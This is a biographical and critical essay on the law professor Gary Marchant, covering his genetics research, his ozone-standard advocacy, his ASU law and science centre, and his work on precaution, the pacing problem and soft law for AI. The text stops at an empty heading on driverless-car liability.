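# Gary Marchant: career and main works in law and technology

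## From fruit-fly genetics to environmental law, 1980–1999

Gary Marchant is a geneticist and lawyer who teaches at Arizona State University (ASU), where he directs the Center for Law, Science and Innovation. He studies how law copes, or fails to cope, with new technology. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) read him chiefly for two ideas, the pacing problem and soft law. The pacing problem is his term for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. Soft law means measures, such as codes of conduct, principles and private standards, that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. He has applied soft law extensively to AI, and the Arizona Board of Regents lists two research projects on the subject that he led between 2019 and 2024. He worked in a fly laboratory and a Washington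 law firm before turning to these questions, and some of his later argument already appears in what he wrote there.

### Vital genes in an unmapped region

Marchant earned a BSc (1980) and a PhD in genetics (1986) at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. His doctoral work focused on a part of the fruit fly's (*Drosophila melanogaster*) third chromosome that geneticists had found very hard to study.

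A chromosome is a long thread of DNA, and cells pack some stretches more tightly than others. The tightly packed material, called heterochromatin, lies mostly around the centromere, where the chromosome's two arms meet. It consists largely of repeated sequences and can switch off ordinary genes that end up beside it. According to Syrzycka, Hallson and colleagues (2019) in *Genetic and Molecular Analysis of Essential Genes in Centromeric Heterochromatin*, it makes up about a quarter of the female fly's genome, and genes there are hard to map by the standard method. That method depends on paired chromosomes swapping segments, which they rarely do in heterochromatin. Marchant wanted to know whether the heterochromatin of chromosome 3 contained genes that a fly needs to survive.

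In his thesis, *The genetic analysis of the heterochromatin of chromosome 3 of Drosophila melanogaster* (1986), Marchant looked for vital genes in the heterochromatin by breaking the chromosome and seeing which flies died. He started with flies whose two left arms shared one centromere and whose two right arms shared another, then recovered chromosomes whose arms had separated again, often losing a piece of heterochromatin. He tested 443 of these chromosomes that were lethal to any fly inheriting two copies, by crossing the stocks that carried them. If a fly with one damaged chromosome from each parent survives, each chromosome must supply what the other lacks, so the two losses affect different vital genes. If the fly dies, both chromosomes probably lack the same gene. The pattern of deaths revealed seven separate vital regions, six on the left arm and one on the right. Marchant then used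 EMS, a chemical that causes mutations, to produce 75 more lethal mutations, which revealed four more vital genes.

He and the geneticist David Holm published the work in *Genetics* as two papers, one on the broken chromosomes and one on the chemical mutations, both titled *Genetic Analysis of the Heterochromatin of Chromosome 3 in Drosophila melanogaster* (1988). The thesis lists eleven vital genes, but Syrzycka and colleagues credit the published papers with at least twelve and describe them as the first such screens of this region. Later researchers have identified most of the left-arm genes at the molecular level. Syrzycka's group raised the count for that arm to at least 25 and was still using fly strains that Marchant and Holm had made three decades earlier.

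By the time he finished, Marchant had decided he did not want to spend his life "counting fruit flies", as he told the Flinn Foundation in *Geneticist lawyer welcomes new class of biotech law students to ASU* (2005). He was more interested in the overlap between genetics and public policy. He went to Harvard on a four-year postdoctoral fellowship to study science and technology policy. The master's in public policy took only two years, so he looked for a way to use the other two. He says that law had always intimidated him but played a prominent part in every issue he worked on, and that he "sort of backed into law school".

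He received both degrees in 1990. According to Marchant's *Curriculum Vitae*, he graduated first of 540 in law and had won the prize for the top two first-year students. He was an editor of the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* and editor-in-chief of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, which was then new. Its first volume included an article he wrote.

### "Modified Rules for Modified Bugs"

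The article *Modified Rules for Modified Bugs* (1988) concerns microbes engineered for outdoor use, such as protecting crops from frost or breaking down hazardous waste. In June 1986 the Reagan administration had published a Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among five agencies working under ten existing statutes. Many in industry found the rules too strict, while environmental groups found them too weak.

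Marchant traced how three events in 1987 had hardened the dispute. In April, Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed some 2,500 strawberry plants in northern California with a bacterium altered to inhibit frost. It was the first authorized field test of a microbe made with recombinant DNA, and it followed lawsuits, local opposition and the discovery that the company had already tested the microbe illegally on the roof of its headquarters. In August, a five-member panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that engineered organisms posed no special hazards. Critics attacked the panel's reasoning and its makeup, since it had only one ecologist. The same month, it emerged that Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, had injected engineered bacteria into elm trees without permission, as an act of civil disobedience against rules he thought ludicrous. Industry saw the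 frost test as a case of a nearly harmless product ruined by delay, while environmental groups concluded from it that companies would not obey the rules and that agencies could not make them.

Marchant attributed much of the difficulty to timing. He wrote that government was, perhaps for the first time, regulating a technology before it had caused any harm or revealed any risk. That might well be sound policy, but it left regulators with almost no data on the disputed question of how dangerous the releases were.

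The statutes made matters worse, because Congress had written them with other things in mind. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) meant to review many of the microbes under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a law about chemicals. Under that Act a manufacturer must notify the agency before producing a new chemical, and the agency then has ninety days to let it through, to restrict it until better data arrive, or to limit or ban it as an unreasonable risk. Marchant went through the places where living things did not fit:

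- The Act covers "chemical substances", and it was open to argument whether a bacterium is one. He thought the EPA probably right that it is, but expected someone to sue.
- Notification applies only to "new" substances. The EPA first proposed to count every microbe made with recombinant DNA as new, so that an altered bacterium would face review while the same bacterium, altered by older methods such as mutation-inducing chemicals, would face little or none. After criticism the agency settled on microbes that combine genes from more than one genus, with separate provision for pathogens.
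- The Act exempts small quantities made for research. That is reasonable for a solvent, but a microbe can multiply once it is outdoors.

The EPA planned to close the research exemption with a new rule. It postponed the rule from November 1987 to March 1988 and then to July, relying in the meantime on researchers and companies to comply voluntarily. Marchant's student article covers a single technology, but it describes a situation he would later generalize, in which an old statute is stretched to cover a new invention, the new rule arrives late, and voluntary measures are used until it does.

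He also criticized the division of labor among agencies. The Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration had reportedly argued for more than a year over whether a cattle drug from the biotechnology company Genentech was a "veterinary biologic" or a "new animal drug". University scientists, who had no regulatory staff, could easily become confused. But Marchant was less critical than some of his sources. He noted that it was clear which agency regulated most products, that cooperation between the agencies was improving, and that any rules for such a varied industry would inevitably be complicated. He then considered changes both inside and outside the existing framework, many of them drawn from proposals already before policymakers.

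### Kirkland & Ellis

Marchant joined the Washington office of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in September 1990, became a partner in September 1995 and stayed until June 1999. He practiced environmental law, occupational safety and health law, and administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Marchant lists appearances for clients before the US Supreme Court, five federal courts of appeals (the D.C., First, Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits), federal district courts and state courts, but he does not name the cases or clients. Much of his work was before federal agencies, including the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Toxicology Program, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. He also handled product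 liability suits and toxic torts, in which people sue over injuries they attribute to a harmful substance.

Marchant kept up academic work alongside his legal practice. He developed the first course on law, science and technology at George Mason University's law school, according to the ASU News article *Regents' Professor is leading scholar of law, policy and science*. His most important article of these years is "More Good than Harm: A First Principle for Environmental Agencies and Reviewing Courts", which he wrote with his Kirkland & Ellis colleague Edward Warren and published in *Ecology Law Quarterly* in 1993. They argue that an agency may create or enlarge one risk by attacking another, so it should satisfy itself that a measure does more good than harm overall, and courts should expect it to have done so. In 1997 the EPA issued a regulation that, in Marchant's view, failed this test.

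### The 1997 ozone standard

Ozone high in the atmosphere shields the earth from ultraviolet light, but near the ground it is the main ingredient of smog and irritates the lungs. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set a national limit for it at a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and to review that limit every five years. Since 1979 the limit had been 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. In July 1997 the agency replaced it with 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours. The new limit was stricter, since the agency estimated that an eight-hour limit of 0.09 would have matched the old protection. It cited evidence that people exercising for long periods at such levels suffered temporary pain, inflammation and reduced performance, and some evidence of more hospital visits by people with asthma and similar conditions.

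Marchant attacked the decision the next year in *Turning Two Blind Eyes* (1998). He disclosed in a note that he represented industry clients on this standard and said the views were his own. The article is best read as advocacy, though by someone who knew the rulemaking in detail.

His opening charge was that the EPA had refused to consider costs. The agency's own analysis put the cost of full compliance at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits at between $1.5 billion and $8.5 billion, yet the agency said it had not used this analysis in choosing the limit. Marchant thought this could not be true, because the EPA conceded that it could find no threshold below which ozone was harmless. If only health counted, a lower limit would always be better, and the agency would have had to choose zero. It chose 0.08, so it must have considered something other than health. Its science advisers had told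 it that no "bright line" separated the options and that the choice was one of policy. One reason the agency gave for rejecting 0.07 was that it was closer to the peak levels that occur naturally in some places, which, as Marchant pointed out, is a reason about feasibility.

In his view, the pretense also had a financial cost. The EPA judged compliance by the fourth-highest reading of the year, averaged over three years. According to its own figures, using the fifth-highest instead would have cut the annual cost of partial compliance from $1.10 billion to $0.89 billion with little or no loss to health. An agency that could discuss costs openly might have chosen that option, or at least would have had to explain why it didn't.

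The EPA replied that it had no choice, because Congress had considered feasibility and deliberately chosen to protect health regardless. It relied on *Lead Industries Association v. EPA*, a 1980 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national regulations. Marchant answered that the Act does not forbid the EPA to consider costs, and even requires the science advisers to report on the economic effects of meeting the standards. He also pointed out that *Lead Industries* was decided before *Chevron* (1984), in which the Supreme Court distinguished statutes with one clear meaning from ambiguous ones that an agency may read in any reasonable way. He argued that the older case therefore showed only that the EPA was allowed to ignore costs. This was the weakest part of the article, because in his own footnotes Marchant describes *Lead Industries* as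 holding that the EPA "could not" consider cost, and cites two later decisions to the same effect, one of them about ozone.

He thought the EPA was on "even shakier ground" in ignoring what he called health disbenefits, the harm that cleaner air might do. Ground-level ozone absorbs ultraviolet-B, the radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Only about a tenth of atmospheric ozone is in the lower atmosphere, but molecule for molecule it absorbs more ultraviolet than the ozone higher up. The Department of Energy had urged the EPA to take this into account. The department estimated that if the new standard reduced total ozone overhead by half a percent, each year there would be 2,000 to 11,000 extra cases of non-melanoma skin cancer, 130 to 260 extra melanomas with 25 to 50 deaths, and 13,000 to 28,000 new cataracts in the country. Two staff members of the White House budget office calculated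 that the dollar value of this harm might be similar to that of the rule's respiratory benefits.

The EPA did not deny the effect, but it argued that such estimates overstated the fall in ozone about threefold, that the uncertainties were large, and that Congress wanted it to weigh only the harm a pollutant does. Marchant objected to the appeal to uncertainty because the EPA had restricted chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that destroy high-altitude ozone, on evidence no firmer. The Act's text supported him better here than it did on costs, since it requires the EPA to gather the science on "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant's presence in the air, and screening out ultraviolet light is such an effect. He added that the EPA's reading would require it to ban oxygen, which can also damage the lungs.

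His health comparison was less even-handed than his reading of the statute. He set skin cancers against "short-term reversible effects" on the lungs because those effects were the main grounds the EPA gave for the rule. But, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the article, the agency's benefit analysis also counted some deaths avoided. The Regulatory Analysis Program (1997) had already made a similar complaint in comments filed in March 1997, objecting that even if the law ruled out considering costs, the EPA appeared to have ignored important effects on public health.

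### What the courts decided

Industry groups and several states sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* in May 1999, a month before Marchant left the firm. The court followed *Lead Industries* on costs, but it agreed with the challengers on ultraviolet light and ordered the EPA to consider ozone's protective effect. It also found that the agency had no intelligible principle for choosing one limit over another, so the agency's reading of the Act unconstitutionally delegated legislative power to it. Marchant had made a similar complaint when he wrote that an unelected agency could set any limit it thought "appropriate".

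The Supreme Court took up the case as *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* and in 2001 ruled against industry on costs without dissent. Justice Antonin Scalia, whose opinion Craft quotes in testimony to the House science committee, wrote that the wording of the Act made it "fairly clear" that the agency may not weigh costs when it sets the limits. The Court also reversed the constitutional ruling, finding that the Act did supply a principle because "requisite" means neither higher nor lower than public health needs. The order to consider ultraviolet light, which Marchant's side had won by arguing about health disbenefits, survived because the EPA had not appealed it. In 2003, however, the agency reviewed the evidence, judged it too uncertain to justify a looser limit and kept the standard at 0.08 parts per million.

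His claim about what the EPA really does has held up better than his claim about what the law allows. When the agency tightened the limit again in 2015, *Lost in the Ozone Again* (2015), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, which had no sympathy for industry's position, accepted that costs were legally irrelevant but called it "dubious" that the EPA had ignored them. However, the new limit was 0.070 parts per million, and Marchant had written in 1998 that a limit of 0.07 or lower would have caused "unacceptable economic havoc". Engines and power plants became cleaner in the seventeen years between, so the later decision does not prove him wrong about 1997. It does suggest caution about such industry forecasts, and the same post cites a study by the research institute Resources for the Future that found no support for industry's claims about the cost of tighter ozone limits.

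After *Whitman*, only Congress could require the EPA to weigh costs in setting air-quality standards. Marchant turned to the question the Court had left open, which was how an agency that may consider only health should justify the limit it chooses when it finds no safe level of pollution. He and Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, addressed it in "Shifting Sands: The Limits of Science in Setting Risk Standards", published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2004. They argued that scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill at each level of pollution, but science cannot determine how many illnesses are acceptable. By presenting its ozone and fine-particle limits as scientific findings, the EPA avoided defending that judgment, and its reasons shifted from one decision to the next. Marchant had moved to ASU as an associate professor in August 1999, so he no longer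 had to reconcile such work with a client's case.

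## Building a law and science centre at Arizona State University

Marchant has spent the rest of his career at ASU's law school, now the Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law. He became director of its law and science center in July 2001, almost two years after he arrived, and a full professor in July 2003. He also became a professor in the School of Life Sciences in 2004. In 2005 the university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics named him Lincoln Professor of Emerging Technologies, Law and Ethics.

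ASU named Marchant a Regents Professor, its highest faculty rank, in 2011, though he dates the title from January 1, 2012. The Arizona Board of Regents probably approved the title in 2011 for the following year, as ASU News' *ASU names 4 Regents Professors for 2026* (2025) reports it did in November for the 2026 group. Since 2024 he has also been Clarissa Cerda Professor of Law and Technology. He still runs the center in late 2026. ASU Law's *Center for Law, Science and Innovation* lists him as faculty director and Regents Professor, and he also appeared under the Cerda title at the center's conference in May.

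Students voted him the law school's professor of the year in 2007 and 2011. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts influential restatements of American law, elected him a member in 2013. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected him a fellow in 2019 for his work where law, science and biotechnology meet. He was one of 443 new fellows that year and one of eight in the section on the societal impacts of science and engineering, according to ASU News' *ASU Law professor receives lifetime fellowship honor*.

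### What the center does

ASU opened the Center for the Study of Law, Science, and Technology in 1984 (1983 according to an ASU Law blog post). The university describes it as the first of its kind in the country. According to ASU News' *ASU law center commemorates 25th anniversary*, many of the law faculty had graduate training in a science, and in the early years they used the center mainly to talk and write among themselves. ASU appointed Marchant to broaden it. Under him, the center was among the first at any law school to offer courses on nanotechnology law and on neuroscience and the law, and it became more involved in policy debates. In January 2010 the dean, Paul Schiff Berman, gave it its present name, the Center for Law, Science and Innovation, and announced new programs in sustainability and public health law.

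The center now supports more than 50 courses. Its stated mission is "to use law to enable innovation for the betterment of society", an aim Marchant shares. He told ASU News after the AAAS election that technologies such as AI and gene editing raise real concerns but have "almost unlimited benefits", and that he wanted to manage the concerns without stopping progress.

Much of the center's work consists of meetings. Marchant lists about sixty conferences and workshops he led or helped lead between 2004 and 2024. Their subjects included brain scans as courtroom evidence (2007), virtual worlds (2008), addiction research (2009), concussions (2015), blockchains in the courts (2018) and quantum technology (2024). This range reflects what he said he liked about leaving legal practice. He told ASU News in 2011 that when a new technology raised a policy question, he could turn to it at once without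 worrying that he had to "do something else for a client". He also returned to some subjects. He held workshops called "Pacing Law and Ethics with Science and Technology" in December 2008 and in 2011, and one on pacing governance in 2012. He had therefore been discussing the pacing problem with colleagues for more than two years before he published a book on it.

Several of his students became co-authors. The center awards the Strouse Prize each year to an outstanding graduate, and at least four winners have written with him: Rachel Lindor (2011) on driverless cars and medical liability, Joshua Covey (2017) on AI in legal practice, Lucille Tournas (2018) on soft law, and Walter Johnson (2020) on lawmaking during the pandemic.

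### A master's degree in biotechnology law

In June 2004 the Board of Regents approved a one-year master of laws in biotechnology and genomics, open to people who already had a law degree. It covered topics such as the confidentiality of genetic tests, the regulation of genetically modified crops, cloning and medical malpractice. The Flinn Foundation's *ASU to offer nation's first master's in biotech, genomics law* (2004) reported that the school would take just ten students in the first year. By the following June, thirteen had enrolled for the first autumn.

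Marchant argued that there was already legal work in biotechnology but not enough lawyers trained to do it. When he left Harvard in 1990, he said, none of the country's top firms handled biotechnology cases, and by 2004 there were thousands, according to BioSpace's *Arizona State University To Offer 1st Master's Degree In Biotech, Genomics Law*. He was promoting a new degree and gave no source for the figure. He told the Flinn Foundation in 2005 that no other school had such a program because most practicing lawyers had never had the chance to study genetics and only a few law professors around the country knew the field. ASU had seven or eight such professors, more than one for every two students in the first class.

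He also concluded from the fight over genetically modified food that the ethical, social and legal side of a technology needs attention at the start and "not just as an afterthought". That is a reason to train lawyers before disputes arrive, and it fits what he wrote as a student about regulators who had almost no data when they first faced engineered microbes.

ASU still offered the degree in 2026. ASU Law's *Biotechnology and Genomics* describes courses in bioethics, patent litigation, nanotechnology and neuroscience, among others, and states that applicants need no background in science. The school also accepts lawyers who trained abroad.

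### The conference on emerging technologies

The center held its first conference on the Governance of Emerging Technologies on May 20 and 21, 2013, at a resort in Chandler, Arizona. Biology dominated the program, with a dinner talk by the Harvard geneticist George Church and sessions on synthetic biology, nanotechnology, neuroscience and genomic medicine. Marchant gave a paper with Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, on how to coordinate the many bodies that try to govern a new technology. One session dealt with "smart machines", including whether machines can have rights and how to verify compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons. Only one talk in the program, ASU Law's *First Annual Conference on Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2013), has AI in its title, and that title also names robots, desktop manufacturing and biomedicine.

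Four years later, AI had moved to the main hall. ASU Law's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2017) lists a lunchtime address by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, followed by a panel on developing AI responsibly. The opening panel covered existential and catastrophic risks, with speakers from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Another panel discussed "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show serious harm. Its speakers included Adam Thierer of George Mason University, who had argued for this view, and Ellen-Marie Forsberg, a Norwegian researcher. Marchant still spoke mainly about biology, including whether doctors must contact former patients when the meaning of a genetic test changes, and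 gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population.

The thirteenth conference met on May 21 and 22, 2026. ASU Law's schedule, *Governance of Emerging Technologies and Science*, lists 23 parallel sessions, 11 of them with AI in their titles, including sessions on liability, children and AI in the courts. Marchant moderated the closing panel, on AI companions and intimate robots, and spoke on two others, one on human oversight of AI decisions and one on using blockchains to track carbon credits.

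These meetings have also let him present his own ideas to people with a stake in them. In a 2024 session on soft law, he joined Thierer and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. According to ASU Law, the moderator came from a center that promotes industry self-regulation. In a talk at the 2026 meeting, Ali Ekber Cinar of McGill University questioned whether law is truly unable to keep up with technology.

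### The syllabus in the binder

Around 2014 a law student asked Marchant to supervise a project to put together the syllabus and readings for a course on AI law. Marchant thought it "a complete waste of time" but reluctantly agreed. Five years later, when he was about to teach such a course himself, he looked for the student's binder and found it. He told the story in an interview for ASU News' *Exploring the intersection of law and technology*, adding that AI was "just something in science fiction" when he began his legal career.

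The story is more surprising than he makes it sound, because by 2014 he had already named the pacing problem and published on the international governance of military robots (2011) and on who should pay when a driverless car crashes (2012). He knew that particular machines would raise legal questions. But he evidently had not foreseen, as the student had, that AI would become a subject of its own, which a law school would want to teach to students with no special interest in cars or weapons.

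He now teaches the course under the title "Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy & Ethics", along with another on standards, soft law and industry self-regulation. He encourages students to use AI as an assistant or co-author on their papers, but not to have it write the whole paper. He said in the same interview that he now gets very few poor papers. This is his own impression, and better papers don't necessarily mean that students have learned more.

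The law school offers classes on AI in legal operations and on lawyers' professional duties when they use AI, and it requires first-year students to train on AI tools. It has also set up an AI and Legal Tech Studio to build tools and teaching materials. Sean Harrington directs the studio under Marchant's guidance, according to ASU Law.

### Journals and a book series

From 2003 to 2012, Marchant was an associate editor of *Dose-Response*, a journal about how a substance's effects change with the amount. Much of the journal was about hormesis, the disputed idea that some things that are toxic in large doses do good in small ones. In 2001 he had published an article on a regulatory precedent for hormesis and an editorial with the toxicologist Edward Calabrese, its best-known advocate. They urged that risk assessments count the health benefits of pollutants. This was similar to Marchant's complaint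 that the EPA had considered only the harm ozone does.

From 2008 to 2016 he edited a book series for the academic publisher Springer, the International Library of Ethics, Law and Technology. His longest association, though, is with *Jurimetrics*, a quarterly on law and science that first appeared in 1959. The center publishes it jointly with the American Bar Association's science and technology law section, and students edit it. Marchant has repeatedly introduced special issues or groups of articles there, often on the subject that occupied the center at the time:

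- public confidence in genetically modified foods (2003)
- personalized medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes (2008)
- the governance of emerging technologies (2015 and 2016)
- soft law and its lessons for AI (2020)

For the 2020 issue, he and his colleagues commissioned four histories of soft law in other fields. Diana Bowman wrote on nanotechnology, Yvonne Stevens on the life sciences, Cary Coglianese on environmental technologies and Thierer on information and communications. Marchant, Tournas and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez wrote the introduction and conclusion.

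### Who paid for the research

Federal agencies funded most of the larger projects on which Marchant lists himself as principal investigator, the person responsible for a grant. The AI project had a private funder.

| Funder | Subject | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | Genetic susceptibility and environmental regulation | 2003–2005 |
| Department of Energy | International coordination of nanotechnology governance | 2007–2009 |
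| National Science Foundation | Adapting law to rapid technological change | 2009–2012 |
| Department of Energy | Public and private ways to govern nanotechnology before regulation | 2010–2012 |
| National Institutes of Health | Doctors' liability and personalized medicine | 2012–2015 |
| Charles Koch Foundation | Soft law for AI | from 2019 |

The first of these grants, worth $500,000, paid for a study of how the Human Genome Project could and should change environmental regulation, since genes make some people more vulnerable than others to a given pollutant. Marchant and his colleagues held a workshop at ASU in January 2005 and planned a book of almost thirty chapters. He edited it with two members of the grant team, Richard Sharp and Jamie Grodsky, and it came out in 2008 as *Genomics and Environmental Regulation*. He returned to air-quality standards in one of his own chapters.

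The Department of Energy grants came from a program on the ethical, legal and social implications of its genomics research. In March 2011, during the second grant, Marchant held a workshop on soft law for nanotechnology, so he was working on soft law with federal support years before he applied it to AI. He published his book on the pacing problem during the National Science Foundation grant. The Arizona Board of Regents lists the liability grant as ending in July 2016, a year later than Marchant does. It also lists him as one of six co-investigators, most of them from outside the law school, on a joint Intel and ASU initiative from 2018 to 2021.

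The Charles Koch Foundation, which the industrialist Charles Koch established, funded the project that produced the 2020 issue of *Jurimetrics*. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* describes the project's three stages: drawing lessons from older technologies, studying existing soft law for AI, and finding ways to make such measures more effective and credible. The grant also let the center hire students to do original research, analyze the data and write articles. The center now keeps a public database of more than 600 soft-law programs for AI. The Board of Regents dates the first of Marchant's two AI projects from September 2019 but names no funder for either. Marchant also wrote an essay on open-mindedness in science for a series the foundation published in 2021.

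## Main works: precaution, the pacing problem, soft law and liability

The soft-law project funded by the Koch Foundation continued a line of argument Marchant had been developing since the early 2000s. He began with a book about regulators who act on too little evidence. He then asked why legislatures and agencies so often act too late, and what could substitute for them in the meantime. His most recent answer relies on private standards backed by the threat of lawsuits.

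### Precaution in the European courts

The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators may or should act against a possible harm before the science is certain. The European Union wrote it into its treaty in 1992 without defining it. Critics predicted that such a vague principle would lead to arbitrary decisions, and Marchant and Mossman (2005) tested this prediction in *Arbitrary and Capricious*. Kenneth Mossman was a professor of health physics at ASU who studied the effects of low-level radiation. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supported the research and published the first edition in 2004.

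Marchant and Mossman studied court rulings because regulators usually cited the precautionary principle without explaining it, whereas judges have to give reasons. Up to February 2004, the EU courts had cited the principle in 60 decisions. It played a major part in 14, of which the side relying on it won seven, and a minor part in the other 46. The courts ruled on the relevant issue in 34 of those 46, and the side invoking precaution won 25. They concluded that the courts were using the principle selectively to reach extreme results in certain cases, rather than to raise protection evenly.

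The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. With so few cases, a gap between 50 and 74 percent could easily arise by chance. A win rate also does not measure consistency, because the cases differed in their facts and legal questions.

The rulings themselves are better evidence. Only one, *Artegodan*, tried to define the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance declared that public health takes precedence over economic interests, but then overturned the European Commission's decision to withdraw certain obesity drugs, although an expert committee had found that they did little good and might do serious harm.

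Marchant and Mossman gave most attention to the EU's ban, in December 1998, on four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed in small amounts to speed growth. The EU banned them for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that one of them, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk and that the EU could safely wait for studies already under way. The committee had not yet reported on another, bacitracin, which farmers had used for more than forty years. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban on both. It required "as thorough a scientific risk assessment as possible", but allowed the EU to rely on the committee's analysis of virginiamycin while rejecting its conclusion. Marchant and Mossman called this "truly Orwellian". They contrasted it with a case about the hormone progesterone, in which the court held that the Commission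 had acted unlawfully by going against its scientific committee.

Some of the other contradictions they cite are less damaging. They often compare a court's judgment with the opinion of an advocate general, a legal adviser whose recommendation the judges can reject. For example, an advocate general would have let Denmark ban a cranberry drink with added vitamin C, but the European Court of Justice corrected this extreme reading of the principle, overturning the ban because Denmark had not shown a real risk.

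Legal scholars also disagree about the virginiamycin ruling, which they call *Pfizer*. Vesco Paskalev, writing at the European University Institute, argues that the judges checked whether the EU had departed from expert advice arbitrarily and held its reasoning to a very strict standard, without deciding the science themselves. This is the best answer to Marchant's book, because he and Coglianese had argued that science cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. He could therefore hardly object to politicians departing from a scientific committee's advice as long as they explained why.

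However, the protection depends on judges' willingness to apply it. A critic complained in *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that the court had endorsed the *Pfizer* test in a later case but then let the Commission invoke precaution without effective scrutiny. Marchant and Mossman had feared a similar outcome.

### Why the law falls behind

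Marchant set out his argument about the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In his chapter he gave two reasons for the gap. First, legislators write statutes as if technology and society stood still, and they seldom revise them. Second, legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to act while technology has sped up. The first reason recalls his student article on engineered microbes, which the EPA had to regulate under a law about chemicals.

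He has since used self-driving cars as a fuller example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, and the law requires each standard to rest on objective, repeatable tests. Marchant (2025) points out in *Swords and Shields* that a manufacturer can easily design a driverless car to pass a test it knows in advance. The danger lies in situations that nobody foresaw. The Department of Transportation warned in 2016 that the technology might outpace its usual procedures, and in 2020 NHTSA suggested that writing special standards might be premature.

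But NHTSA held back partly because it feared that a rule written with too little knowledge would do harm, and Marchant himself calls the decision to wait prudent. If waiting is sometimes wise, a gap between law and technology is not always a problem.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, turns this objection into a general theory. He rejects the call to "future proof" the law with new statutes for each technology. He argues that the general law of property, contract and tort (the law of compensation for injuries) already covers most of what new machines can do, because a wrong such as fraud is the same whatever tool is used. Statutes aimed at one technology fit poorly as technology changes. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and a decade later extended it to practically any computer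 connected to the internet. Once office workers commonly had such computers, prosecutors could argue that breaking an employer's computer policy was a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by six votes to three. Dickinson would let innovation go ahead by default and leave courts to deal with injuries as they occur.

He cites Marchant as an authority both for the gap between law and biotechnology and for the view that agencies lack the powers, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively. He does not present his argument as a reply to Marchant. Marchant is not an obvious target for it either, since Marchant doesn't think Congress can solve the problem by legislating faster.

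Dickinson and Marchant differ over what should fill the gap. Dickinson trusts judges to apply old duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, to new facts. Marchant thinks judges and juries need help to work out what reasonable care means for a machine they do not understand. Under Dickinson's approach, somebody must also be hurt before the law responds, a problem Marchant's approach is meant to reduce. The injured person must then prove what went wrong, which Marchant expects to be difficult and expensive for a product as complex as a driverless car.

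### Giving soft law some force

Marchant's main candidate to fill the gap is soft law. A private committee can draw on engineers who know the technology first-hand, revise its standards without the procedures that slow an agency, and write them for many countries at once. For example, the safety organization UL published a standard for autonomous products in April 2020 and a second edition in March 2022. Congress has favored private standards since 1996, when it told federal agencies to use them unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

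Soft law has an obvious weakness, which is that nobody has to comply. In a count of soft-law programs for AI published in 2021, Gutierrez and Marchant found 634 from the years up to 2019. Only about three in ten mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. The count predates ChatGPT, so it describes an early stage of AI governance, when organizations were issuing principles much faster than they were working out how to apply them.

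In "Soft Law 2.0: An Agile and Effective Governance Approach for Artificial Intelligence" (2023), Marchant and Gutierrez accept that soft law has often lacked both force and credibility. Companies can ignore it, and the public may suspect that companies support it mainly to avoid real regulation. The paper proposes a "tool box" of incentives and indirect enforcement. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, and a government can require its suppliers to conform. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then does not. Courts can also consider a standard when they decide who pays for an accident. Marchant has worked out this last method in the most detail.

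Much of this force comes from hard law, since the trade commission relies on a statute and a court's judgment is binding. Soft law of this kind therefore depends on the institutions it was meant to avoid because they were slow, although they have less to do when someone else has written the norm. Enforcement is also riskier when the norm is vague. Marchant and Mossman had complained that the precautionary principle "morphed from soft law into hard law" while still undefined. A vague promise to build "responsible AI" would cause the same trouble if courts began to enforce it, while a detailed engineering standard would be much safer.

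In 2024 Marchant predicted that courts, not Congress, would settle AI's legal questions. This has partly come true. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press, in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026), reported that OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. But filing a suit does not settle a legal question, and many suits end in private agreements that leave no ruling for later cases. Legislatures may still settle some of these questions, since OpenAI has also said that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

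### Who pays when a driverless car crashes

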